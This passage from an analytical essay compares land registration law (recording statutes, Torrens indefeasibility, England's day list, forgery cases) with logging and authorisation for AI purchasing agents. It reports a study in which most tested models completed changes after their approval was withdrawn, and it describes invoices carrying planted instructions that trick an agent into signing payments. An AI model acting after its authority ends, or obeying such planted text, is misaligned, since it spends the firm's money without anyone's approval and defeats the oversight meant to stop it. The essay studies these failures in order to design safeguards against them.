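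Better evidence doesn't seem to exist. In *Integration of the Blockchain Technology into the Land Registration System*, Lazuashvili (2019) found no research comparing blockchain with other options before the pilot and no evaluation of its cost-efficiency. Lazuashvili's survey respondents named better security, transparency and traceability as the main benefits. Even Graglia and Mellon, whose think tank had co-founded an organisation with Bitfury, stress that Bitfury started with a registry that donors had already spent years improving.

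The added layer does protect against one real danger, an insider who edits a title after the registry has published its hash. It would not detect an edit made before then, although U4 knew of no such case. An agent log is similarly vulnerable between an event and the first checkpoint after it.

### Sweden

Sweden's land authority, Lantmäteriet, already ran a reliable register, and its problem was delay. A sale took four months on average from contract to transfer, according to Blockchange's *Addressing Transaction Costs Through Blockchain and Identity in Swedish Land Transfers*. Lantmäteriet's *The Land Registry in the blockchain* (2017) describes a test with two banks, a telecoms company, the blockchain firm ChromaWay and a consultancy.

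They built a smart contract, a program that advanced each sale only when the right party had signed the right message. For example, when the buyer's bank approved a loan, the program started the next step automatically. Proskurovska (2023), in *Re-inventing housing finance with blockchain*, reports that the contract cut the process from months to hours and passed its test in 2018, but never went beyond a prototype. Sweden still lacked a law allowing digital signatures on property sales.

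The banks instead adopted Tambur, a platform that connects them with estate agents without using a blockchain. Its users agree by contract to complete certain steps on time, and the provider can sue those who don't. Much of the delay was a coordination problem that ordinary software backed by a contract could address.

The prototype also covered the homes with better records and left out apartments owned through housing cooperatives, which account for about two-thirds of Swedish home sales. Each of roughly 26,000 cooperatives keeps its own record of who has borrowed against its apartments, and lenders can miss a debt when those records are incomplete. ChromaWay's design could have been adapted to apartments, but someone would first have had to collect reliable data from the cooperatives. Proskurovska, drawing on 24 interviews, suggests that the state also had reason not to create a new class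 of mortgage alongside the old one, because doing so could unsettle investors in mortgage bonds.

### Fitting a ledger into a Torrens system

Even a title register, which has one authoritative entry for each plot, may be hard to combine with a blockchain. Galloway and colleagues examined the idea after South Australia announced a plan in 2019 to sell twentieths of a land title, called "bricklets". Investors would trade them on a blockchain, and the official registry would record them too. The researchers concluded that the trading was technically possible but that the plan did not explain how to connect the two records.

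That connection is difficult because a title entry depends on data held elsewhere. In Queensland, the entry refers to a survey plan, which links the plot to separate systems for tax, valuation and planning. Courts and registrars also need to change entries without the owner's consent, for instance when a divorce court awards a house to one spouse. Graglia and Mellon therefore recommend a private ledger on which officials can add reversing entries, with only the hashes on a public blockchain.

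Agent logs have similar dependencies. The entry for the £40,000 payment might identify the payee only as supplier 4471, with the name and bank account stored in the firm's purchasing system. If an employee later overwrites that supplier's details, the log will still verify, but it will point to the wrong company. The firm would need to put a digest of the supplier's record in the payment entry and keep that version of the record.

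## Which of two conflicting entries comes first

The approaches described so far start to diverge when two entries conflict. Each needs a rule that decides priority by when someone acted, when someone recorded the act, or what the other party knew at the time. Land law has tried all three, and they can produce different winners from the same facts.

### First in time and the American recording rules

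Suppose Ann sells her house to Cara on Monday and dishonestly sells it again to Gus on Tuesday. Gus records his deed on Wednesday and Cara records hers on Thursday. At common law Cara wins, because Ann had nothing left to sell by Tuesday. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, says this principle, "first in time, first in right", would always decide priority if the states had not passed recording acts. This rule is hard on Gus, who may have had no way to discover Monday's sale.

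Recording acts protect some later buyers. Under a race statute, the first buyer to record wins, even if he knew of an earlier sale. Ohio and Pennsylvania use this rule for mortgages. Under a notice statute, a later buyer who pays without knowing of the earlier sale wins, even if he never records. Under a race-notice statute, such as California's, the later buyer must both lack notice and record first.

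Recording still matters under a notice statute because it gives later buyers constructive notice. If Cara had recorded on Monday afternoon, Gus could not have claimed ignorance. But the order of recording does not decide priority. Texas has a notice statute, and under the state's title standards, as presented by UTCLE, the University of Texas's legal education programme, examiners should not presume that the first deed filed has priority. If Cara had recorded on Wednesday and Gus on Thursday, Gus would still win in Texas because he bought on Tuesday without notice of Cara's deed. He would lose in a race or race-notice state.

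Stewart's *Underwriting Manual* (2005), from a title insurer, lists a fourth type of statute, which gives the first buyer a grace period to record. With a week's grace, Cara's Thursday recording would beat Gus's Wednesday one. The first buyer doesn't have to rush to the recorder's office, but nobody else can fully trust the index during that week.

### England's day list

England ranks conflicting entries mainly by the order of applications, and what a buyer knew about an unregistered claim generally makes no difference. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 12* describes the day list, on which the registry notes applications and certain searches as they come in. An application normally counts as made when it goes on the list, regardless of when the parties signed the deed. If the registry is slow to list it, an application that arrives before noon still counts as made by midnight at the end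 of that day, and a later one by midnight at the end of the next business day.

Two applications can tie for priority. The applicants may agree on an order, and if they don't, the registrar proposes one and they can object. Where one transaction depends on another, as a buyer's mortgage depends on the purchase, the registrar assumes the order that allows both to take effect.

If applications rank only by arrival, someone else can apply after a buyer pays but before the buyer applies, so English law lets buyers reserve a place in the order. Before Cara pays Ann for her house, Cara's lawyer requests an official search with priority, which goes on the day list at 10:29 on day 1. On day 6 Ann's brother applies to register the house as a gift to him, and the registry postpones his application. Cara's lawyer applies at 11:59 on day 30, and Cara still ranks ahead of the brother. The protection lasts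 until midnight at the end of the 30th working day after the search application, and only a buyer, tenant or lender who gives value can get it. A second search starts a new period but does not extend the first, so a rival who applied before the second search could rank ahead.

Cara's purchase completes when she pays and takes the keys, but Ann remains the legal owner until the registrar registers the transfer. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) counts 587,000 outstanding applications of this kind. An earlier upload, *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), gave the number as 433,000, but the 8% fall from about 636,000 reported in both versions fits only the larger figure. The registry completes half of these applications within 8 days. Others wait far longer. The registry's main measure of age, which covers 95% of the waiting applications of each major type, was 8.9 months,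 down from 11.9 a year earlier.

Cara keeps her place despite the delay, because the registry protects her interest from the moment it receives the application and backdates the eventual entry to the application date. But the register can be months out of date about who has bought what. A careful reader also checks the day list, and an official search shows the pending applications. AULA's public register, which may be the last place to show a revocation, would need a similar list of pending changes.

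### A payment two seconds after a revocation

Suppose the finance manager revokes the purchasing agent's permission to pay at 10:00:00, and the log records the revocation at 10:00:05. The agent signs a £40,000 payment to the steel supplier at 10:00:02, and the log records it at 10:00:03. The revocation resembles Monday's sale and the payment resembles Tuesday's. The supplier is in Gus's position, since it has delivered steel and is relying on authority that had already ended. A contract between the firm and the supplier could adopt any of the recording rules.

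The table shows which event would prevail, first on these facts and then with one change at a time:

| Rule | Original facts | Supplier hears of the revocation at 10:00:01 | Payment logged at 10:00:07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in time | Revocation | Revocation | Revocation |
| Race | Payment | Payment | Revocation |
| Notice | Payment | Revocation | Payment |
| Race-notice | Payment | Revocation | Revocation |

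On the original facts, all three recording rules uphold the payment, because it reached the log first and the supplier didn't know about the revocation. If the supplier hears of the revocation at 10:00:01, only the race rule upholds the payment. If the log records the payment at 10:00:07, two seconds after the revocation, only the notice rule upholds it. A ten-second grace period would make the revocation prevail in every column, since the revocation reached the log within five seconds. A supplier that knew about the grace period could protect itself by waiting ten seconds and checking the log before shipping.

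The race rule, which favors whichever entry is logged first, is the easiest for software to apply. But it suits a county better than a firm that writes its own log, because a firm that regretted a payment could delay logging it and log a revocation of the agent's authority first. The first-in-time rule, which favors the earlier act regardless of when it was logged, puts the whole risk of a slow log on a supplier who could not have seen the revocation.

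The notice rule is closest to *Drew v Nunn*, where the trader's ignorance kept the husband bound. Notice is also the hardest event to prove, because the firm would need evidence that its message reached the supplier at 10:00:01, and a supplier who wants the money has a reason not to acknowledge the message. An automatic delivery receipt from the supplier's system would settle most such arguments, if the parties had agreed beforehand that delivery counts as notice.

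These rules allocate the loss between the firm and the supplier, but whether the agent disobeyed anyone depends on what it had been told by 10:00:02.

### What timestamps, sequence numbers and hash chains can prove

In the original example, the hash chain places the payment before the revocation. An auditor who verifies the chain can tell that the payment entered the log first, but may wrongly conclude that the agent still had permission when it paid. The chain preserves the order in which the logging software handled the entries, even if a slow connection reversed the events on their way to the log. The log can therefore mislead an auditor even if nobody has altered it.

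The time written inside each entry seems to solve this, but it comes from a clock that may be wrong or that the operator may control. Even honest clocks disagree a little. Suppose every clock is within ε seconds of the true time, and two events carry the readings a and b, with a the earlier. The true times could be as late as a + ε and as early as b − ε, so the first event certainly came first only if

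b − a > 2ε

The revocation and the payment are two seconds apart, so the auditor can tell which came first only if each clock is off by less than one second.

A trusted timestamp replaces the operator's clock with an outsider's. The firm sends a digest of the payment instruction to a timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the current time. If the stamp reads 10:00:04, the instruction existed by then, although the agent could have signed it half an hour earlier. To establish an earliest time as well, the agent can include in the instruction something nobody could have predicted, such as the digest of a checkpoint published at 10:00:01. The agent must then have signed between 10:00:01 and 10:00:04. If the revocation carries a timestamp from before 10:00:01, the auditor can be confident that the finance manager signed it before the agent signed the payment.

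A signed and timestamped revocation does not prove that anyone had received it. A dishonest manager could sign and timestamp one every morning, keep it private, and produce it only if a payment went badly. This is a good reason to make a revocation count from when it is received, as an English land registration application does.

Sequence numbers order entries without relying on clocks. If one system numbers its entries, an auditor can see the order in which it assigned the numbers and notice if one is missing. But revocation 812 on the permission server and payment 90,455 at the bank come from separate counters, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which came first. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a method for shutting down an agent's authority that deliberately avoids such comparisons. Each outside service orders events only against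 its own cut-off.

A reference from one record to another is more informative. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of a grant authorised each operation. If the payment cites version 7 and the revocation created version 8, the auditor knows that the payment tool relied on the old version, regardless of the timestamps. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, calls for each credential check to state where the status came from, when the checker observed it, and how fresh it was. An entry showing that the tool read "valid" from a stored copy at 9:59:58 would explain the payment better than "valid" alone.

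Publication delay adds to the uncertainty. Certificate Transparency logs give a submitter a signed promise to publish a certificate within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours. The promise is evidence that the log received the certificate, but until the period ends, a missing entry doesn't show that nobody submitted the certificate. Under Emirdag's 300-second limit, the payment and the revocation could reach the custodian in either order, and a contract that adopted the race rule would let the operator choose which one takes priority.

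### How long a revocation takes to arrive

A two-second gap between a revocation and a payment is realistic. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports tests of a program that stands between agents and cloud systems and checks a certificate before allowing a change. The broker checked a central service for revocations every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average to start refusing requests, and 5.2 seconds at most. If delays were spread evenly between zero and 5.2 seconds, a payment made two seconds after its revocation would have about a 60% chance of going through.

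When the researchers simulated losing contact with the revocation service, the same prototype failed safely, rejecting every request once its stored copy of the revocation data was five seconds old. Some credentials it had already issued were harder to revoke. Temporary access to Amazon's cloud lasted at least 15 minutes, although other controls limited what anyone could do with it.

A delay that hardly matters for a person can matter a great deal for a fast agent. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares four ways to end an agent's access. In the simulation, an agent performs 100 operations per unit of time, and a message takes 5 units to arrive:

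| How access ends | Limit on operations after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies the agent | speed × message delay | 500 |
| The agent checks when it uses a credential | speed × (message delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after 60 units of time | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential expires after 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

These results follow from the formulas, so the simulation is not evidence of how real systems behave. A limit on the number of operations holds however fast the agent works, but the credential must be renewed every 50 operations. The limit does not restrict the size of each operation, so fifty payments of £50,000 would still total £2.5 million.

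Could the agent simply notice that its permission has gone? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models on eighteen tasks in which they read an approval, prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. The table counts the runs in which the model finished with a change it no longer had authority to make:

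| Model | No signal | Notice sent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filters blocked some requests. In many runs without a signal, the model could not have discovered the change. But even when a model's ordinary reading tools would have revealed it, every model went ahead at least half the time. The status tool helped GPT a lot because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, whereas the other models did so in fewer than half.

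A notice worked well for the three stronger models, but it has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Our purchasing agent would be in the same position if notice of the revocation reached it at 10:00:03.

### Letting one system set the order

For a payment, the system that releases the money is the nearest equivalent to the registry's single day list. If the bank or payment tool checks the grant and pays in one indivisible step, no revocation can take effect between the check and the payment. Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with agents that fixed software and published the result. In twelve runs with the three stronger models, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the state of the files accepted all twelve publications,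 while one that also checked the permission accepted none. In eleven of the runs with the permission check, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

The single step is harder to arrange when one organisation holds the grant and another makes the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The idea comes from computing, but it closely resembles an English priority search, which also reserves priority for one named transaction for a limited time.

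A reservation remains usable after the grant behind it has ended. If it lasts τ seconds and both clocks are within ε of the true time, the agent can use it up to τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, that is eleven seconds. A reservation issued at 9:59:58 would let the payment through at 10:00:02 despite the revocation. A firm that can't accept this needs reservations it can cancel, or a way for both services to commit at the same moment.

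Reservations also help when several agents act at once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of two purchasing agents that share permission to buy a single item. If both check the remaining quantity before either buys, each will see one left and place an order. The log can show which order came second, but the firm will still own two items. The system therefore has to check the quantity and reserve it in one step. A single agent can also buy twice if it retries after a timeout when its first order had gone through. The paper offers these cases as illustrations and does not measure how often they happen.

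Some actions are already under way when the revocation arrives. An agent may have queued a payment or scheduled it for the evening, and stopping the agent does not stop the payment. Zhu and Wang propose a fence at each outside service, a point after which the service refuses anything that depends on the old permission. In their tests, already scheduled actions went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission centrally, but failed once the service had a fence. The tests covered only 17 cases and involved no real providers, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but little about how it would perform at a bank.

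With a fence, the revocation takes effect at the bank when the bank installs the fence, even though the finance manager acted earlier. Any payment the bank accepted before that moment still stands, and the bank has to account for it. An agent that also uses a cloud provider and a mail service loses its authority at three slightly different times. Zhu and Wang's method certifies the shutdown only when every service has supplied its evidence, and returns "indeterminate" if any service does not.

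## Forged authority behind a valid entry

Rules of priority are meant for cases where both entries rest on real authority. Ben's deed to Cara lacks that authority because he forged Ann's signature. Ben has vanished with the money, so at least one of Ann, Cara and Dev (Cara's lender) will lose unless somebody compensates them. Countries with similar deeds and registers differ on who bears the loss.

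### Void deeds in the United States

In an American recording system, Ann keeps the house and Dev's mortgage is worthless. New Jersey's courts, for example, generally treat a forged deed as void from the start, according to National Law Review, so Cara also has nothing to sell to a later buyer. AARP notes that most buyers have title insurance, but a cash buyer without it may never recover the money.

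The county's index still shows a deed from Ann to Cara, so Ann may have to bring an action to quiet title, a lawsuit that establishes who owns the land. She will need to prove that she owned the house and that the sale was fraudulent.

The result can change if Ben lied to Ann instead of forging her signature. Suppose she signed a real deed to Ben because he promised to pay the next day, though he never intended to. American courts generally call such a deed voidable, meaning it transfers the house until a court cancels it. If Ben sells the house to Cara before then, and she knows nothing about the lie, she usually keeps it. Unlike the forged deed, this one had Ann's consent, even though Ben got it by lying.

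### Immediate indefeasibility

Most Torrens systems favour Cara. The leading case is *Frazer v Walker* (1966), from New Zealand. Mrs Frazer forged her husband's signature to mortgage property they owned together. The lenders registered the mortgage and, when they weren't repaid, sold the property to Walker, who didn't know about the forgery. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, held that registration had given the lenders a valid mortgage even though the document behind it was void, so Walker's title was valid too.

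The lenders had relied directly on a forged document, as Cara did. Under this rule, known as immediate indefeasibility, Cara owns the house as soon as the registrar enters her name. Dev's mortgage is valid, and Ann has to seek compensation. Ann could recover the house from Cara only if an exception applied, for example if she proved that Cara had taken part in the fraud.

The High Court of Australia followed the same approach in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971). The Breskvars had borrowed $1,200 from Petrie. As security, they gave him their certificate of title and a signed transfer with the buyer's name left blank. Petrie filled in the name of his grandson, Wall, and registered the transfer. Wall then sold the land for $3,500 to Alban, a company that knew nothing about the fraud. The Breskvars discovered the fraud and lodged a caveat, a formal warning on the register, after Alban had completed its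 purchase but before it had registered its own transfer.

The court held that Wall became the owner on registration, although the Breskvars could have taken the land back from him because of the fraud. Chief Justice Barwick called the Torrens system one of "title by registration". The Breskvars and Alban both had unregistered claims. The Breskvars' claim was older, but they had supplied the signed transfer that made the fraud possible, and the court preferred Alban's. The Breskvars later claimed on the state's compensation fund and lost again, because the six-year time limit had run from their loss of the land in 1968 and had expired.

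Immediate indefeasibility also gives lenders less reason to check whom they are dealing with, since a registered mortgage can bind the owner even if the borrower was an impostor. Queensland and New South Wales later passed laws that require lenders to take reasonable steps to confirm the borrower's identity, and a lender who doesn't can lose the mortgage.

### Deferred indefeasibility

An older Privy Council decision, *Gibbs v Messer* (1891), had reached the opposite result. Mrs Messer, a landowner in Victoria, left her certificate of title with her solicitor. He forged a transfer to Hugh Cameron, a fictitious person, and then mortgaged the land in Cameron's name. The Privy Council held that the mortgage did not bind Mrs Messer, because the lenders had dealt with a forger rather than a registered owner.

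Some lawyers drew a wider rule, deferred indefeasibility, from *Gibbs v Messer*. Under this rule, registration does not protect a person who takes directly from a forger, but it does protect the next honest buyer. *Frazer v Walker* and *Breskvar v Wall* rejected the rule and limited *Gibbs v Messer* to little more than cases involving invented owners.

Ontario's Court of Appeal chose deferred indefeasibility in *Lawrence v Maple Trust* (2007). Someone posing as Susan Lawrence had sold her house to a second fraudster, who mortgaged it to Maple Trust. The court gave Lawrence her house back free of the mortgage. It reasoned that the lender had a chance to uncover the fraud because it dealt with the fraudster, while Lawrence had no such chance.

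In our example, Ann would recover the house from Cara, who bought through Ben's forgery. If Cara had already resold it to an honest buyer, Hal, then Hal would keep it. Dev's position is less certain. His borrower, Cara, was a real and honest registered owner, which suggests that his mortgage should survive and Ann should get her house back with Cara's debt attached. But his loan paid for the purchase, and his lawyer could have examined the forged deed. A court might decide that he also had a chance to catch the forgery, as an Ontario judge decided about a lender in much the same position in *Reviczky v Meleknia* (2007).

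### England

In English law, the outcome depends heavily on who is living in the house. Under section 58 of the 2002 Act, Cara becomes the legal owner on registration, but the forgery makes the entry a mistake that a court or the registrar can correct. Schedule 4 generally protects an owner in possession against a correction that would harm their title. The protection fails if the owner contributed to the mistake through fraud or a lack of proper care, or if it would be unjust to leave the mistake uncorrected.

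If Ann never moved out, she will therefore usually get her title back. If the house was empty and Cara moved in, Cara will usually keep it. The state can compensate whichever of them loses. English courts have disagreed over how far a correction can affect people such as Dev, who dealt with the wrongly registered owner. In *Swift 1st v Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a lender could claim compensation after losing a forged mortgage that it had accepted in good faith.

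| System | Who gets the house | Dev's mortgage | Hal, if he buys from Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recording | Ann | Void | Loses the house |
| Immediate indefeasibility | Cara | Valid | Keeps the house |
| Deferred indefeasibility | Ann | Uncertain | Keeps the house |
| England | Usually Ann or Cara, whoever is in possession | Uncertain if Ann wins | Usually keeps it once he moves in |

There is a case for favoring Ann because she could not have prevented the fraud and money is a poor substitute for a home. But if buyers like Cara can't rely on the register, they must investigate every earlier sale, an expense that title registration was supposed to remove. Deferred indefeasibility is an attractive compromise because each buyer has to check only the seller. It is still hard on Cara if Ben's false passport would have fooled a careful lawyer, because she then had little real chance to uncover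 the fraud.

### How common forgery is

Forgery seems to be rare in England and Wales. HM Land Registry identified 86 fraudulent applications among 4,429,092 in 2024–25, or about one in 51,500. It paid £398,964 on four claims that year. For 2025–26, it reports preventing 63 fraudulent registrations, affecting more than £63 million of property, among 4,615,622 applications. The fall from 86 to 63 may mean little, because the first figure counts applications identified as fraudulent and the second counts registrations prevented.

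The cost of fraud and forgery claims rose in 2025–26, when five claims led to £779,088 in compensation for losses and £153,798 in costs. They made up fewer than 1% of claims paid but 38% of the money, and a single forged transfer cost £580,183. The registry received another nine fraud claims during the year, valued at just over £6 million, although it often settles claims for much less than their stated value.

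Neither set of figures measures how many forgeries succeed. The registry can count only the frauds that somebody notices, and payments may relate to forgeries from years earlier. One gang can also change the totals substantially. A group whose main offender was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2025 was linked to 29 applications, equal to a third of the number identified in the whole of 2024–25.

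American data is much less precise. No national statistics track title theft, according to *Deed Fraud* (2025), a guide from the law firm Wilentz, and the closest FBI count combines real estate fraud with rental fraud. That count appears to be the source of the national figures in Janoski (2026), *New Jersey deed fraud is rising. Watchdog urges state action*. Complaints rose from 9,359 in 2024 to 12,368 in 2025, and reported losses rose from about $173.5 million to $275 million, though an unknown share of those losses did not involve deeds.

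New Jersey's State Commission of Investigation concluded in a September 2026 report that the number of people impersonating sellers "may still be relatively low, but is increasing". Janoski reports that the FBI knew of at least 135 incidents of deed fraud in the state between 2020 and March 2026, more than in any other state except Florida.

That ranking is hard to reconcile with local data. It implies that Pennsylvania had no more incidents than New Jersey in those six years, yet National Law Review cites about 240 reports from Philadelphia alone in 2023 and 2024. The two counts may define deed fraud differently, but the FBI's count probably misses many cases. The FBI believes the true total is higher because some victims don't report the crime and some reports end up in other categories. Other owners don't know they are victims, or have died without anyone managing their estate.

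The commission found that real estate scams had increased since the pandemic, as DiFilippo (2026) reported in *Watchdog calls for NJ legislators to do more to prevent real estate fraud*. One reason is that more sales now take place remotely, so nobody meets the supposed owner. AI could make this worse by producing convincing identity documents, voices or live video. The English and American totals don't count forgeries made with AI separately, so we can't tell from them how often this already happens.

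Better signatures may help. Since August 2025, HM Land Registry has been ready to accept deeds with qualified electronic signatures. The signing service first verifies the signer's identity with biometric checks such as facial recognition, and the deed needs no witness. Ben would have to get past the identity check, which AI-generated images might help him do.

### Valid signatures on acts nobody approved

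An agent's log can contain a properly signed entry for an act that nobody authorised. A thief who steals a purchasing agent's signing key can instruct a bank to pay £40,000, and the signature will verify. A thief can also do this without stealing the key, by planting an instruction in an invoice that tricks the agent into signing the payment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats planted instructions as a way around authorisation. It compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a program that uses its real authority on behalf of someone who has none. The payment tool should therefore check whether the right person authorised this specific payment, rather than whether the agent holds a valid credential.

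They suggest tracing two paths before each action. One is the path of authority, which runs from the finance manager through the firm and its agent to the payment tool. The other is the path of the information that prompted the action. With the doctored invoice, the path of authority looks perfect, but the path of information shows that the account number came from a document written by an outsider, who had no right to decide where the firm's money goes. An investigator whose log recorded only the path of authority would have no reason to suspect the payment.

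Surapani and colleagues want every significant action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few systems that reliably meet all three conditions.

### A click without a grant

Many agents ask a person to confirm an action before taking it, but the value of the confirmation depends on who records it. Zhao illustrates this with the invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a separate authorisation server issues and records the grant. A grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.

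The first email passes. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery a second later. All three records show the same recipient and attachment.

Two days later the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody using the same user's account confirmed the email in the chat window, and the gateway's log shows the delivery. The authorisation server's log has no grant for the email. If that log is complete, the email broke the policy, and the firm can no longer claim that every such email in March complied.

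Zhao's verdicts depend heavily on whether the server's log is complete. For another email in the example, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour during a storage migration. Zhao judged that email "undecidable" because the firm may have had a grant and lost the record of it.

The click is weak evidence of approval because the software under suspicion recorded it. Zhao's proof works like the one about omitted actions. Both logs could contain the same entries whether or not the user approved the press address and the attachment, so no rule based only on those logs can safely establish that a person approved them.

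The same argument applies if the server records an approval but omits an important detail. If its entry reads "send the document" without naming a recipient, the user may have meant to send it to the firm's lawyer. An outside record of approval therefore has to include whatever determines the action's effect, which means the recipient and attachment for an email and the account and amount for a payment.

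### What the IETF draft requires

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, takes the same position on clicks. It explains how agents can use OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Its contributors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. According to its IETF page, a working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. Adoption gives it more standing than the individual drafts on log formats. Zhao's example relies on the successor, *AI Identity Management System*.

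Under the July 2026 text, the finance manager would sign in to the authorisation server directly, preferably with a passkey, and approve the access the agent requests. The server would then give the agent a token that identifies both the agent and the manager. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal them.

Confirmations inside the agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to turn them into a grant from the server, for example by having the server send a request to the manager's phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for such requests suits the start of a task better than the middle, when an agent is most likely to need approval.

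The draft is weaker at proving that a person approved an exact amount. It recommends transaction tokens, each of which works for a single transaction and becomes invalid if anyone changes the amount. These are mainly meant to stop a thief from reusing a token as it passes between parts of a service. A token for £40,000 shows that the amount has not changed since the server issued the token, but a person may never have approved that amount.

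The draft's minimum audit record has a similar gap. It must include the agent, user, tool, requested action, decision and time, but it need not include the recipient or the amount. A firm could meet the requirement and still be unable to show that anyone had approved a £40,000 payment to a particular account. Zhao recommends adding such details.

### Approving the exact payment

The Breskvars' signatures were genuine, but they had left the transferee's name blank on the transfer. The purchasing agent's grant similarly does not specify the bank account, so a planted instruction can supply one.

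A stricter grant would cover a payment only if

account(payment) = account(grant)

amount(payment) = amount(grant)

t(approval) < t(payment) ≤ t(expiry)

where t is the time of each event. The payment tool would also have to mark the grant as used, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice. If the tool checks these conditions before it releases the money, a changed account number will stop the payment. If an auditor checks them later, the same comparison will reveal the fraud but not bring back the £40,000.

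Approving 10,000 invoices individually, at 30 seconds each, would take the manager more than 83 hours, and a person who clicks "approve" that often will probably stop reading. Zhao's policy allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient. A firm could similarly let the manager approve a weekly list of accounts and amounts, and reserve individual approval for new suppliers and changed account numbers.

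If the agent prepares the list from the doctored invoice, the manager will see the criminal's account number next to a familiar supplier's name and may approve the payment. The authorisation server would then record the approval accurately, even though the payment is fraudulent. The server could reduce this risk by comparing each account with the supplier details on file and highlighting any difference, provided that the agent can't edit those details.

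The table shows what an auditor would find in each case, assuming that grants specify the account and the amount:

| What happened | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent's stolen key | Valid signature, or no entry | No matching grant |
| A planted instruction changed the account after approval | Valid signature | No matching grant |
| The agent's interface logged a click | Valid signature | No matching grant |
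| A thief used the finance manager's login | Valid signature | Matching grant |
| The manager approved a criminal's account by mistake | Valid signature | Matching grant |

An auditor can use an outside record of approval to detect the first three problems, but not the last two. Zhao's proof assumes that an approval under a person's account came from that person, so it does not cover a stolen login. Passkeys and approval requests sent to a separate phone make a login harder to steal, but if a thief succeeds, the auditor will have to ask the manager whether the approval was genuine, much as a lawyer would have to ask Ann whether she sold her house.

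### Who should bear an agent's unauthorised act

Suppose a thief uses the agent's stolen key to order £40,000 of steel, has it delivered to a rented warehouse, and disappears with it. The supplier checked the signature and delivered in good faith. If the order is void, like a forged American deed, the supplier loses the steel. If a valid signature is enough to bind the firm, as registration is enough to secure title under immediate indefeasibility, the firm has to pay for steel it never ordered. A deferred rule would leave the loss with the supplier but protect a finance company that had bought the supplier's unpaid invoice without knowing about the theft.

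Ontario's reasoning offers a sensible way to choose who bears the loss. The person who deals with the forger should bear it if they had a real chance to discover the forgery. A supplier who can see only a valid signature has no such chance, whereas the firm could have protected its key. But the firm could let suppliers use its authorisation server to check whether a grant covers a particular order. The check would take seconds, and a supplier who skipped it would have a weak claim against the firm.

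Planted instructions make the firm's position worse. The agent had a real grant and used its own key, so the firm is like Ann when she signed a real deed because Ben lied to her. American law usually protects an innocent buyer in that case. The firm also chose which documents its agent could read and act on. A supplier who acted honestly and did not write the planted instruction should normally be able to enforce an order within the agent's published limits.

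These arguments are about what contracts and courts should do, so examining the log can't settle them. A contract that made every signed entry conclusive would adopt immediate indefeasibility without the state compensation that Torrens systems pair with it.

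## Clerical errors and how to correct them

If Ann sells Cara the house at number 12 and a clerk types number 21, somebody has to correct a record that people trust partly because it is hard to change.

### A deed missing from the index

In February 1941 Harry McCain sold a property in the Anchorage district to E. M. Anglin. The recorder copied Anglin's deed into the books but never entered it in the index. McCain sold the same property to Lingo in 1947, and Lingo sold it to the Mortensens the next year. When Anglin threatened to evict them, they sued Lingo, who had promised them a good title.

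In *Mortensen v. Lingo* (1951), the US District Court in Alaska had to decide whether the law should treat Lingo as if he had known about Anglin, though nobody suggested that he had. Congress had taken Alaska's recording law from Oregon, whose supreme court had held in 1875 that the index was not part of the record. On that view, Anglin's deed gave notice to everyone despite the recorder's mistake. Judge Folta refused to follow such an old decision. Anchorage's deeds filled more than 100 large volumes, and he agreed with an Iowa court that a deed "might as well be buried in the earth" if nothing showed where to find it. He ruled that Anglin's deed had given Lingo no constructive notice.

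Anglin had bought first and recorded his deed, but the recorder's omission still left him exposed. The judge admitted that either answer would be very hard on an innocent person. A later law, *Action Against Recorder and State* (Alaska Statutes, 2008), lets a court order a recorder to index a document properly. The corrected index would warn future buyers, but it would probably come too late to protect the first buyer against someone who had bought while the entry was missing.

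### One strip of land on two titles

The Court of Appeal case *Parshall v Hackney* (2013) concerned a triangle of paving in Chelsea, 4 metres long and less than 2 metres wide. The triangle had been part of the title to 29 Milner Street since 1904. In 1980 the Land Registry registered number 31, across a private road, and included the triangle in that title too. The owners of number 31 put up a chain in 1988 and used the space for parking. In October 2000 the registry computerised the plan of number 29 and accidentally left the triangle out.

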